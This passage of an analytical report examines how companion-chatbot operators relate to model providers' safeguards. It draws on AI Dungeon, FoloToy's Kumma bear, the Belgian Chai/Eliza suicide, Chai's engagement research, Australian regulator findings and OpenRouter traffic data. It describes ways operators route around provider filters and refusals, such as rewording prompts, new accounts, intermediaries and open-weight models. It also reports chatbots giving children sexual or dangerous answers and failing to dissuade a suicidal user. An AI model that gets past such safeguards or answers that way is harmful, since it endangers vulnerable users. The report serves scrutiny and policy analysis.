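The same design would be more worrying in a companion app. Suppose a provider's filter flags messages about suicide as well as sex, and the operator sends every flagged message to its own model. A user who says she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow would then get her answer from the operator's model because the filter correctly flagged her message. Unless the operator has built something to help her, a more accurate filter would only send more people like her to the model with the least outside supervision.

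Latitude later changed its main provider and redesigned the game so that it no longer depended on a single one. A provider that threatens to cut Latitude off now has less leverage than OpenAI had in 2021. By 2023 Latitude was also encrypting stories, collecting data for its models only from players who opted in, and promising that no human would moderate unpublished content. These changes improve privacy, but they also leave fewer people able to notice when something goes wrong.

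Latitude's approach to refusals has changed as well. A 2024 AI Dungeon help page, *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, describes a refusal in a story as a "model hallucination" caused by "censored training data". It suggests in general terms that players retry or reword their instructions. The page distinguishes these refusals from Latitude's own filter for sexual content involving minors, which remains in place.

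Some of those refusals are presumably mistakes, such as refusing to write an ordinary sword fight. Others are trained behaviour that the developer intended, and the advice treats both as faults to get past. An operator that helps its users get past them is taking part in the attempt, even if it does so on a public page that any provider can read. If Latitude runs the model itself, no provider's API rule applies, but the page doesn't distinguish between models.

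### The Kumma bear, 2025 to 2026

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sells Kumma, a toy bear, for $99. It presents the bear as a learning tool, but children may well confide in it. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said in NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex* that a child takes a favourite teddy bear everywhere and might share their deepest thoughts with it.

On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. Kumma, FoloToy's teddy bear, did worst. Its default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but customers could choose others through the company's web portal, and PIRG tested more than one. With GPT-4o, the bear explained sexual fetishes after persistent but simple prompting, and once asked the supposed child which would be most fun to explore. With a model from the French company Mistral, it told the testers where to find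 knives, pills and matches and how to light a match. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports which model gave which answers.

FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, later objected that the testers had used words children wouldn't use. That may be true of some of the sexual topics, but a small child can ask about matches. The bear also failed with models from two different companies, which suggests that FoloToy had no adequate safeguards of its own with either model.

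OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. The publicly known trigger was PIRG's report. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told Veltman (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025) that the company's policies prohibit any use of its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors, and that it monitors developers and enforces those rules. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker*).

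AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the bear was back on FoloToy's website on 27 November at the same price, and that the site now listed Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the source of the bear's replies. The next day, FoloToy announced on X that it had reintroduced the bear after a "rigorous review", according to Bacon (2025) in *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*.

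FoloToy may not have simply replaced OpenAI with Coze after the ban. In late November, Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the choices for Kumma on FoloToy's portal. He inferred that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. Neither company answered his questions.

In December, Wang told NBC News that FoloToy's toys ran partly on OpenAI's GPT-5, but an OpenAI spokesperson told the outlet that FoloToy was still banned. In January, at a trade show in Las Vegas, Wang told AFP that the company had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to Swissinfo's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança*. In March 2026, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 and OpenAI was still telling PIRG that it had revoked FoloToy's access, according to Futurism's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*.

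PIRG thought FoloToy's claim might be false. Futurism suggests two other explanations. FoloToy could have opened a new account under another name, or it could be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Opening a new account would probably not be hard, judging by PIRG's own experience of signing up as a developer. Both statements could also be true if FoloToy is using an intermediary with its own OpenAI account, though this is speculation.

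A child would get different protection in each case. If the toy's maker used a new account or an intermediary, OpenAI's classifiers would still check the conversation, but OpenAI might not know that the text came from a toy or that it had banned the maker. If the toy used an open-weight model, the only protection from OpenAI would be whatever trained behaviour remained, and Wang's description would also be wrong, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are hosted models. If the claim was false, the child would depend on Coze or whichever other company supplied the replies.

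OpenAI's statement doesn't settle whether FoloToy was still using its models. A provider can revoke every account it has linked to a business and truthfully say that the business is banned, while the business uses another account that the provider hasn't linked to it. FoloToy could have resolved more of the question by showing a bill. The families who owned the bear had no way to check what either company said.

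PIRG retested the bear after its return and found it "better behaved", a phrase FoloToy quotes in *Building AI Toys for Families*. FoloToy credits stricter rules on its own servers and says it doesn't rely on any single model provider by default. But Wang told AFP that the AI model mattered most, although he also mentioned a larger vocabulary for the filters. Because the model itself is in dispute, the retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from better filters.

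OpenAI's suspension may still have helped, whichever model FoloToy used afterwards. It came with bad publicity just before Christmas, and FoloToy had to convince parents that it had fixed the bear. FoloToy calls its pause in sales "a choice", but it paused at about the time OpenAI withdrew the bear's default model. A less visible operator could have changed models without changing anything else.

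Some lawmakers have since stopped leaving this problem to toymakers and providers. California has enacted a ban on toys with built-in chatbots, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. Such a ban applies to the toy, so nobody has to establish whose model it uses.

### Clashes that never become public

These cases show that operators have used borrowed access, rerouted flagged requests and run one product on several companies' models, but not how common these practices are. Project December came to OpenAI's attention around the time of a newspaper story, and Kumma because a consumer group bought one and talked to it. AI Dungeon is the only case in which OpenAI credits its own monitoring, and Latitude disputes that. An operator with a small audience and no press coverage could do the same for years without leaving a public record. All three disputes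 involved OpenAI, so they show little about how strictly Anthropic or Google treats its customers.

There is little direct evidence that companion operators secretly rewrite context, for example by deleting a user's age or mentions of suicide so that the provider won't see them, and none of these cases provides any. Rohrer's software dropped old messages because they no longer fit in the context, and he explained this openly in an interview. AI Dungeon's advice on rewording instructions is on a public help page.

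That kind of deletion would be hard to document from outside, because only the operator has both the full conversation and the version it sent. Proof would probably have to come from a former employee, or from a court or regulator that can demand the operator's records.

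## The 2023 Belgian death and the Chai app

On 28 March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks talking to a chatbot called Eliza. His widow found the conversations on his computer and phone and let the newspaper read them. The disputes over Project December, AI Dungeon and Kumma left no comparable public record of one person's conversations with a companion. This case also differs from them because Chai, the app he used, ran on the company's own model rather than one from a provider such as OpenAI.

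### Pierre and Eliza

La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children. Pierre worked as a health researcher and had set aside a doctorate. About two years before his death, he began reading intensively about climate change. He came to believe that people could not solve it and that only technology and artificial intelligence might. He withdrew from his family and became very religious. About a year before his death, when he had not yet found the chatbot, Claire persuaded him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

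Claire took little notice when Pierre started talking to Eliza. She later compared the chatbot to a drug in which he took refuge morning and evening. La Libre's journalists found that Eliza agreed with almost everything Pierre wrote and seemed to deepen his fears. Eliza wrote in one reply that his wife and children were dead, and in another that he loved Eliza more than Claire. Pierre eventually raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity through artificial intelligence.

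Pierre told the chatbot, Eliza, about his suicidal thoughts, and it did not try to dissuade him, according to *We will live as one in heaven*, Belga News Agency's summary of La Libre's reporting. In La Libre's account, the bargain was Pierre's idea. The AI Incident Database entry *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* makes a stronger claim, that Eliza encouraged him to kill himself for the health of the planet.

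Claire is convinced that Pierre would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza. A psychiatrist he saw occasionally thinks so too.

### The model behind Eliza

Some coverage linked the death to the wrong company. La Libre's introduction said that Eliza used ChatGPT technology. The Brussels Times made the same mistake in its headline, *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), although the article correctly named GPT-J, an open-weight model from EleutherAI. Chai Research, the company behind the app, had fine-tuned GPT-J. Jason Rohrer had also connected the model to Project December.

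OpenAI therefore was not involved in the conversation and could not filter it. EleutherAI had no reason to receive Pierre's messages either, and it had no customer account to close.

GPT-J is a six-billion-parameter model built to continue a piece of text. EleutherAI had not given it the further training that leads ChatGPT to decline some requests, so Chai had few trained safeguards to remove. Chai's own training pushed the model towards intimacy. Chai co-founder Thomas Rialan said in Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work.

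Someone outside the company may have written the persona. Chai's users can create a character by choosing its first message, giving it facts to remember and writing a prompt. Vice found that the app's default bot was called Eliza, and that searching for the name also brought up several user-made bots with different personalities. The press reports do not show which Eliza Pierre talked to.

Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI expert who discussed the exchanges with La Libre, suspected more direct human involvement. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that someone was having fun with Pierre through the chatbot, and cited casual phrases in the replies such as "Work sucks". Her inference is weak because a language model trained on informal writing can produce such phrases unaided, and she had also read that the platform's bot-makers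 were not allowed to type replies live. Her other criticism is better supported. She said the chat should have stopped or warned Pierre as soon as suicide came up, and that it carried on as if nothing had happened.

### The helpline message and the press tests

William Beauchamp, Chai's founder, told Vice that his team "worked around the clock" on a fix once it heard about the death. When a user raised something that might be unsafe, the app would now show a helpful text underneath, as Twitter and Instagram did. The Markup's *In AI We (Don't) Trust* quotes the wording that Chai gave La Libre: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

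The Flemish newspaper De Standaard had tried the app before the fix. Its report, listed in the AI Incident Database, concluded that the chatbot could encourage suicide. The journalists created a persona of their own and posed as a depressed user. The bot tried to cheer them up a few times but later encouraged suicide, and the app never suggested a helpline. De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot, and a few days later he replied with a screenshot of the new warning. The newspaper also noticed that the app filtered sexual content unless the user switched the filter off in the settings. Chai therefore already had a content filter, but it did not respond to a user who talked about dying.

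When a Vice reporter tested the chatbot after the fix by explicitly asking for help with suicide, it still supplied dangerous information. Beauchamp had sent Vice a picture of the fix working in an easier case, in which a user asked a bot what it thought of suicide and the bot mentioned a hotline.

The design probably explains some of the difference. As Beauchamp described it, the feature adds a message below the conversation but does not stop a harmful reply above it, so a user could see a helpline message and dangerous advice on the same screen. To prevent that, Chai would have needed a classifier that could block the model's replies.

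Neither newsroom's test shows how often the app gave such replies, because the reporters had only a few conversations and were looking for failures. But the safeguard failed when someone plainly asked for help with suicide, which is the situation it was built for. It is also unclear how long the message stayed in the app, and Chai's 2025 answers to Australia's online safety regulator give some reason to doubt that it lasted.

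### Missing controls and the cause of the death

The evidence that the app lacked controls is fairly strong. Pierre wrote about suicide in a companion app, and nothing in the published record suggests that the software interrupted him, gave him a helpline number or alerted a person. Chai added a message soon after it learned of his death, so it had the technology to do this. Reporters who tested the app independently found the same weakness.

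The cause of the death is much harder to establish. Pierre had been deteriorating for two years before he started talking to Eliza, and he had already been unwell enough for his wife to take him to hospital. He might have been drawn to the chatbot because he was getting worse. It might also have made him worse, and both could easily be true. Claire and the psychiatrist knew him, so their opinion is worth taking seriously, but neither could tell what he would have done without those six weeks of conversations.

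La Libre published only a small part of the conversations. VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, had known about the case for weeks and wanted to ask whether Pierre had been psychotic or had taken medication that could affect his behaviour. The family's intermediary considered the questions intrusive, and VRT did not interview Claire. Without that information, an outsider can't say how much Eliza contributed to Pierre's death.

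We also can't tell from this case whether a provider's safeguards would have saved Pierre. OpenAI received Samantha's conversations for about a year before it acted against Project December. A filter might have caught Pierre's messages and shown him a crisis-line number, which he might have ignored. Because the app ran its own model, he lost the chance that a provider's staff or software would step in, but nobody knows how large that chance was.

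### What Chai measured

In the same month as La Libre's report, Chai's researchers published *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023), a paper on how to keep people talking. They started with a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary conversations had led to bland replies. They then trained a second, much smaller model to score the chatbot's responses.

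The scorer learned from 50 million partial conversations on the app. Each one ended with a chatbot reply, and the data included what the user did next. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting and did not press the button for a different reply. When a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies and the app showed the one with the highest score.

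Irvine and colleagues tested this with A/B experiments, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what they do. Short tests, usually twelve hours long, measured conversation length. Longer tests gave each new user one version for 30 days and counted how many were still using it at the end. The table compares the chatbot using each of three scorers with the same chatbot using none.

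| What the scorer predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three scorers, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest users. Avoiding replies that annoyed users did more to make them return, and combining the two aims worked best, raising the share of users active on day 30 by 30.3 percent, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. These changes are relative, so if 10 percent of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best scorer would have raised that to about 13 percent.

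The paper is unfinished, with some results still marked "X%", and it reports Chai's tests of its own product. But Chai had a commercial reason to measure retention accurately, and randomly assigning thousands of users is a good way to do it.

These results are weaker evidence for the value of controlling a model's parameters than they may seem, because the scorer never changes the chatbot's parameters. An operator using a hosted model could also request four replies and show only the best, though it would have to pay the provider for all four.

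Another experiment in the paper separates the effects of fine-tuning and of choosing among replies. Replacing Chai's fine-tuned GPT-J with Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.4 percent. Keeping Chai's version and adding the scorer lengthened them by 36.9 percent, and using Pygmalion with the scorer lengthened them by 54.3 percent. Choosing among replies therefore had about twice the effect of changing the fine-tuning. An operator that runs its own models can do both without a provider's permission, paying only for computing.

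Chai also measured how slower replies affect conversation length. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6.1 percent. A provider that holds back a reply while it runs a safety check may therefore reduce engagement with a companion app even when the check finds nothing wrong. The loss is small compared with the gains in the table, but an operator that routinely runs A/B tests would notice it.

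None of the paper's measures of success concerns harm. The scorer could even penalize safe replies. If the chatbot urged a desperate user to close the app and call someone, and the user did, the conversation would end and that reply would be labeled a failure in the training data. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether the scorer had learned to give such replies low scores. The press reports also don't say which version of Chai's system Pierre used, so the paper is better evidence of the company's incentives than of what happened in his conversations.

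### A different model for every reply

Chai's next experiment is more relevant to operators that split their traffic. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined three small models: Pygmalion and a model of Chai's own, each with six billion parameters, and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion. The software picked one of the three at random to answer each user message and gave it the conversation so far, including the other two models' replies.

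With three equally likely models, each reply has a two-in-three chance of coming from a different model than the one before. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, Beauchamp said a typical session lasts 90 minutes and includes 150 messages. In a session of that length with the blended system, the model would change about 100 times.

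Lu and colleagues gave separate groups of real users the blend, each of its three components, or GPT-3.5, a much larger OpenAI model, and followed them for 30 days. GPT-3.5 held users' attention better than any of the small models alone, but the blend outperformed it on both engagement and retention. Lu and colleagues estimated that the blend needed about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's computation per reply.

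The paper contains some careless inconsistencies. Each group has at least 10,000 users according to the text but 5,000 according to a caption, and the main comparison is from day 20 in one and day 30 in the other. The summary table has no margins of error. The comparison with GPT-3.5 was also uneven, because Chai had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used a scorer to choose their replies, and the paper describes no such help for GPT-3.5. The comparison between the blend and its components is fairer, since they all had the same advantages.

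The experiment doesn't rule out that users noticed the changes and enjoyed the variety, which is roughly how Chai explains the result. Beauchamp told Latent Space that if one model is clever and another is funny, sending half the requests to each gives the user a companion that is both.

A companion can run on more than one model, so an operator that loses access to one provider may be able to move its users to another without losing many of them, which weakens the threat of a ban. Users can react badly when a companion changes what it will do. When Replika, a rival app, restricted erotic roleplay, some people who had come to depend on it had mental health crises, according to Vice. That change removed something they valued, whereas Chai's blend of models kept the persona and the shared history.

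Chai's models worked together because each received the earlier conversation. An operator that split its traffic to hide something from its providers would have to trim that history. Lu and colleagues did not test whether users would tolerate a companion that forgot parts of the conversation. Three small models with similar tuning may also blend more smoothly than hosted models from different companies would.

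For a month, Chai had thousands of users talking to a model behind OpenAI's API and thousands more talking to models with no outside provider. Comparing how the two groups' companions answered messages about suicide could have shown whether going through OpenAI's API made a difference, but the paper reports only engagement, retention and computing cost.

### Whether Chai was escaping a provider

The GPT-3.5 test is the only documented case in which Chai used a closed provider's model. Vicuna was released at the end of March 2023, so at least the part of the experiment that included it took place after Pierre's death. The test therefore can't show that Chai left OpenAI to build Eliza.

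Beauchamp's account of the company's beginnings doesn't include such a provider either. He told Latent Space that his first bot discussed the news and used an external API for a very small model, something like GPT-2. Another company may therefore have hosted Chai's earliest model, but GPT-2 was openly available, and he mentions no dispute over what the bot could write. He then tried a recipe bot, which nobody wanted, and his sister made a therapist bot, which people talked to for an average of 20 minutes. After that, Chai let users create their own characters on GPT-J. He says the company chose its product by watching what people used. Neither he nor La Libre nor Vice mentions a refused application, a warning or a ban, but a founder might leave such an episode out of a friendly interview, so the omission doesn't prove that it never happened.

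Cost alone gave Chai enough reason to avoid GPT-3, however permissive OpenAI's content rules had been. Rohrer's 2021 prices for Project December worked out to 50 cents for about 16 GPT-3 replies, or about $4.70 for a session of 150 messages. Beauchamp said Chai spent roughly a dollar per user a year on its models. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and Rohrer's price may have included a margin, but a free app with long conversations could hardly have afforded GPT-3.

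Chai may also have liked not being bound by a provider's rules, but the sources don't show whether this influenced its choice of technology. Chai Research has since described its bots as running on a "proprietary LLM", which suggests it regards its own model as a selling point.

On the available evidence, Chai operated outside model providers' safeguards but had not set out to escape them. No provider was involved in Pierre's conversations, so the case is a poor example of evasion. It does show the position an operator reaches if evasion becomes too much trouble and it switches to its own model.

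## What companion apps run on, from disclosures and traffic data

Chai built its app on its own models, but it may not be typical, and operators rarely publish what their apps run on. The best evidence comes from an Australian regulator, which made four companies answer questions about their models and filters, and from OpenRouter, which routes requests to models and has released figures on its traffic.

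### Four companies' answers to a regulator

On 16 October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. The notices, which eSafety can enforce with civil penalties, asked how each service had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025. The findings came out on 24 March 2026, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026).

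eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the answers and leaves out some details. The regulator ran no technical tests and did not verify the companies' claims. A company that exaggerated its filters would therefore look better than one that told the truth. The admissions are easier to believe, since a company has little reason to invent a missing safeguard.

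The regulator asked for the name, version and type of every model in use. It published only the types, as percentages of each company's models.

| Service | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | 0% |
| Character.AI | 33% | 0% | 52% | 15% |
| Chub AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | 0% | 17% |

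A proprietary model is one that a company developed and trained for its own exclusive use. A commercial baseline model is the unmodified version that its creator released commercially. Commercial fine-tuned models had further training before their commercial release, and community fine-tuned models are ones that people altered and shared on a platform such as Hugging Face. The percentages require at least nine models for Chai, 27 for Character.AI, nine for Chub AI and six for Nomi.

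A "commercial baseline model" could be open-weight, like Meta's Llama, or available only over an API, like Anthropic's Claude. "Commercial fine-tuned" is ambiguous in the same way. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of any app's conversation passes through a provider's filter. The model names would resolve much of this ambiguity, but they are not in the public summary.

The table also counts models rather than messages, so a model that writes every reply counts the same as one that reads replies aloud. According to eSafety's other figures for Chai, only three of its nine models handled text, images or video, and three of its four proprietary models did. If eSafety classified the models the same way in both counts, these are the same three models, and the five commercial models did other work, such as producing speech or checking content. Every companion reply would then have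 come from one of Chai's own models, even though more than half the models on its list were commercial.

Chai told eSafety that it relied on "an external partner" to host one of those proprietary models and provide its safety mechanisms. The partner checked users' messages but not the model's replies, so no filter would have stopped a harmful reply to an innocent message. Chai did screen replies from the models it hosted itself, using a reward model, the same general kind of tool as the scorer it had used to keep people chatting.

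Neither the partner's identity nor the share of conversations it handled is public. It hosted one in nine of the models, but apparently one in three of those that could send users text or pictures.

It is harder to tell from Nomi's figures how much the company relied on outside providers. Two-thirds of its models were commercial baselines, but those may have produced images, video or speech, since eSafety refers to a "main proprietary model" and Nomi speaks of training its own language model. Nomi also said that it did no initial training on its proprietary model, so despite the label, it must have started with a model that someone else had trained.

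Chub AI, which has since withdrawn from Australia, gave the clearest answer. All its models were community fine-tuned, and it had fine-tuned 56 percent of them further. People need a model's parameters to alter and share it this way, so these were almost certainly open-weight models. Their original developers would have had no technical way to filter Chub AI's conversations.

### Which models had filters

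The next table shows the share of each company's models with any tool to detect self-harm or new child sexual abuse material. "New" means material that is not in the databases investigators use to recognise known images.

| Service | Users' messages: self-harm | Users' messages: child abuse | Replies: self-harm | Replies: child abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 100% | 100% | 89% | 89% |
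| Chai | 33% | 33% | 22% | 22% |
| Chub AI | 0% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Nomi | 50% | 67% | 17% or 83% | 50% |

Some of the low figures are less alarming than they look because eSafety did not expect companies to check the output of models that only read text aloud or detect harmful content. It excluded two-thirds of Chai's models from the count for replies on these grounds, along with the remaining 11 percent of Character.AI's. Character.AI therefore reported checks everywhere eSafety expected them. Chai reported checking replies from two of the three models that needed it, but not from the one its partner hosted. Chai had no tool for checking users' messages on 22 percent of its models, and eSafety counted the partner's model separately.

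The two numbers for Nomi come from a contradiction in the report. According to the main text, 17 percent of Nomi's models lacked a self-harm check on their replies, but according to the chart's description, 17 percent had one. One of these is presumably a mistake. Nomi had one unchecked model if the main text is correct, or five if the chart's description is.

Nomi's proprietary model had no tool to detect self-harm in users' messages. The company said that a properly trained language model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy. So Nomi relied on training to notice a user who said she didn't want to wake up. That may often work, but a filter is useful because it doesn't depend on the model recognising distress.

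Chub AI had no self-harm filter. It screened users' messages only for child abuse, using a list of banned words and phrases, on just over half of its models. For replies, it relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content, and it had no way to verify this.

The table makes no distinction between a word list and a trained classifier, although a word list would probably miss many ways of talking about suicide. The companies could not supply comparable measures of how well their tools worked. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had stopped recording some error rates and had never known others. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its testing didn't produce error rates.

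A filter also has to lead to some useful action. eSafety found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to support when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai had added a helpline message after Pierre's death in 2023, and the finding casts doubt on how long that message stayed in place. Yet Chai told the regulator that a separate model answered messages flagged for self-harm and offered "resources and de-escalation". eSafety's report doesn't reconcile this with its finding. Timing might explain the difference, since Chai was still rolling out the system it described for refusing and redirecting messages.

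Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators. Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff, including engineers who spent up to 40 percent of their time on it. Chub AI and Nomi had nobody dedicated to the work, though Nomi said its seven employees shared it. A provider that sends a warning to an operator this small can't assume that someone there has the time or training to act on it.

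Character.AI reported the most filters of the four services, and it was also the one the most children had tried. eSafety surveyed 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that 5 percent had tried Character.AI, compared with 1 percent for Chai, 0.4 percent for Chub AI and 0.3 percent for Nomi. The survey doesn't cover adults, who may well choose differently.

The answers are now a year old. Chai and Nomi have told eSafety about improvements they have made or planned in how they handle harmful messages.

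### How a router works

A router lets an operator use models from five companies with one account and one version of its code, instead of the five of each it would normally need. The operator sends every request to the router in a standard form and names the model it wants, and the router passes the request on and returns the reply. OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers in 2025.

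Several companies may sell access to the same model. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud service offered. The router can choose between these providers by price or speed. It can also switch to another model to keep an app running if the first has an outage.

Operators have more hosts to choose from with open-weight models, because any company with suitable computers can run one. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured six open models on competing hosts. The same model differed sharply in quality, speed and availability between hosts, and a higher price didn't reliably mean better quality. One host's version answered factual questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. The paper didn't test safety, but its results suggest that operators shouldn't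 assume a model behaves identically on every host. A companion might respond well to a suicidal message on one host and poorly on another.

The provider receives the same text through a router as it would directly, because the model needs the context to reply, but the account may be in a different name. Some customers have the router use the customer's own account with the provider, so the provider can see who they are. Others use the router's account, which makes the router the provider's direct customer, and a companion app's requests arrive alongside those from coding tools and homework helpers. Unless the router passes on a label for the app or its end users, the provider has to work out from the text which requests belong together.

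The router can receive more of the app's traffic than any single provider does. If one router sent the eight risky messages in the earlier example to four providers, it could in principle pool all eight, which the providers can't do. It would need a safety classifier and permission to read the messages.

Routers are mostly a convenience for programmers. In the week before 11 April 2025, the two biggest apps in Fradkin's data were the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, which used 315 billion and 232 billion tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. Shapes Inc and SillyTavern, which let people chat with characters, used about 37 billion each. These figures are not evidence that the character apps chose a router to hide from anyone.

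### Why switching is cheap

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists reasons customers stay with a large American AI company even when a rival is cheaper. These include chat history that is hard to move to another company's chatbot, workplace tools set up around a particular model, and the contractual guarantees that banks and hospitals require.

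Most of this does little to keep a companion operator from switching models. The operator stores the chat history itself, so a new model can continue a three-month relationship. Its product is a conversation, which needs few connections to other software. The main drawback of switching is probably that the persona sounds different, and Chai's experiment with blended models suggests that users may tolerate much of that change.

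OpenRouter's customers switch between models. Fradkin found that new models gained users quickly and levelled off within weeks, and that the same app typically used several models. SillyTavern's users relied most on DeepSeek and Claude, but used many other models in smaller amounts. Shapes Inc ran mainly on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small version of Llama.

An operator that reaches several models through one interface can lose access to one and switch to another the same day, keeping its product running. The operator may not tell users about the switch, and the new model may have different filters or none.

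### What passes through OpenRouter

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Its authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so this is largely a company's study of its own business. They used records of each request, such as its length, time and model, and did not read the conversations.

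The study used OpenRouter's existing automatic system to find out what people were using the models for. The system took a random sample of about 0.25 percent of prompts and replies from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. A Google service then assigned topics to the text, using at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. The study counted a request as role-play if its topic was role-playing games, adult content or certain kinds of creative dialogue. This labelling began in May 2025, so the results by category cover only about half a year.

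A thousand characters is roughly 250 tokens, while the average prompt on OpenRouter had grown to more than 6,000. A companion app's request usually opens with the system prompt, so the first thousand characters would often describe the persona and include nothing the user had said. That may be enough for the system to identify role-play, but not to detect that the conversation has turned to suicide.

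The system also can't replace a safety filter because its results are anonymous and OpenRouter uses them only as totals. If the woman with eight risky messages used an app that shared its data, the sample would have about a 2 percent chance of including any of them.

Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Tunguz (2025), an investor who wrote about the same data, describes a steadier share of 22 to 25 percent with a brief peak of 35 percent. Both can be right if the peak came late in the year, but then the one-third share may have been temporary.

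Role-play made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models handled. Programming came second with 15 to 20 percent. DeepSeek, the most-used developer of open models, got more than two-thirds of its traffic from role-play, casual chat and entertainment. Programming and technology accounted for over 80 percent of Anthropic's traffic, and role-play for very little.

The study's breakdown of role-play traffic shows that some role-play still ran on closed models, meaning those whose parameters are not public.

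| Models handling role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, from China | 8% | about 15% |

The last figure is what remains after subtracting the other two. A caption in the paper instead describes an even split between Chinese and other open models, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the main text describes a large shift in about six months, after which closed models handled about two-fifths of role-play, all of which their providers could subject to API-layer safeguards. Usage that is a small share of Anthropic's business can also be a large share of a small app's, as SillyTavern's heavy use of Claude shows.

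More recent figures suggest that closed models' share of OpenRouter's total traffic has since fallen substantially. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, used OpenRouter's data to estimate weekly traffic, counting the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All traffic, trillion tokens | Closed models of the four companies, trillion tokens | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
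| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

At the July rate, OpenRouter would process the earlier study's 100 trillion tokens in about 12 days, so that study's percentages may already be badly out of date. The remaining 77 percent includes any closed models from other companies, so it is not all open-weight. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, a market-research estimate, attributes more than half of mid-2026 traffic to Chinese open models.

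The four companies' weekly tokens nearly tripled between January and July 2026, while everyone else's grew about fifteenfold. This looks more like new uses starting on cheaper models than existing customers leaving to avoid a filter, although the totals could include some of both.

Taboga doesn't separate role-play from other uses, and no newer version of the study's role-play breakdown seems to be public, only a ranking. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* listed two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 in the top three places. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and Tencent does so for many of its models. The ranking is consistent with a continued move towards open-weight models but doesn't measure it.

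### Price as a rival explanation

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-play because they are "often less constrained by content filters". This is plausible, but their data show which models people used, not why. Open models are also much cheaper, which could be another reason.

Price matters a great deal to companion apps because their users send many messages and each request resends part of the conversation. Suppose a user exchanges 150 messages in a session, the figure Chai's founder gave, and each request and its reply total 3,000 tokens. At the average prices OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025, the session would cost the operator about 88 cents on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18 cents on DeepSeek V3 and 7 cents on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Daily sessions would cost about $27 a month on Claude and $5 on DeepSeek. An operator charging $10 a month would therefore have to stop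 using Claude even if it never refused a request.

Businesses with no reason to evade safeguards also switch models. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

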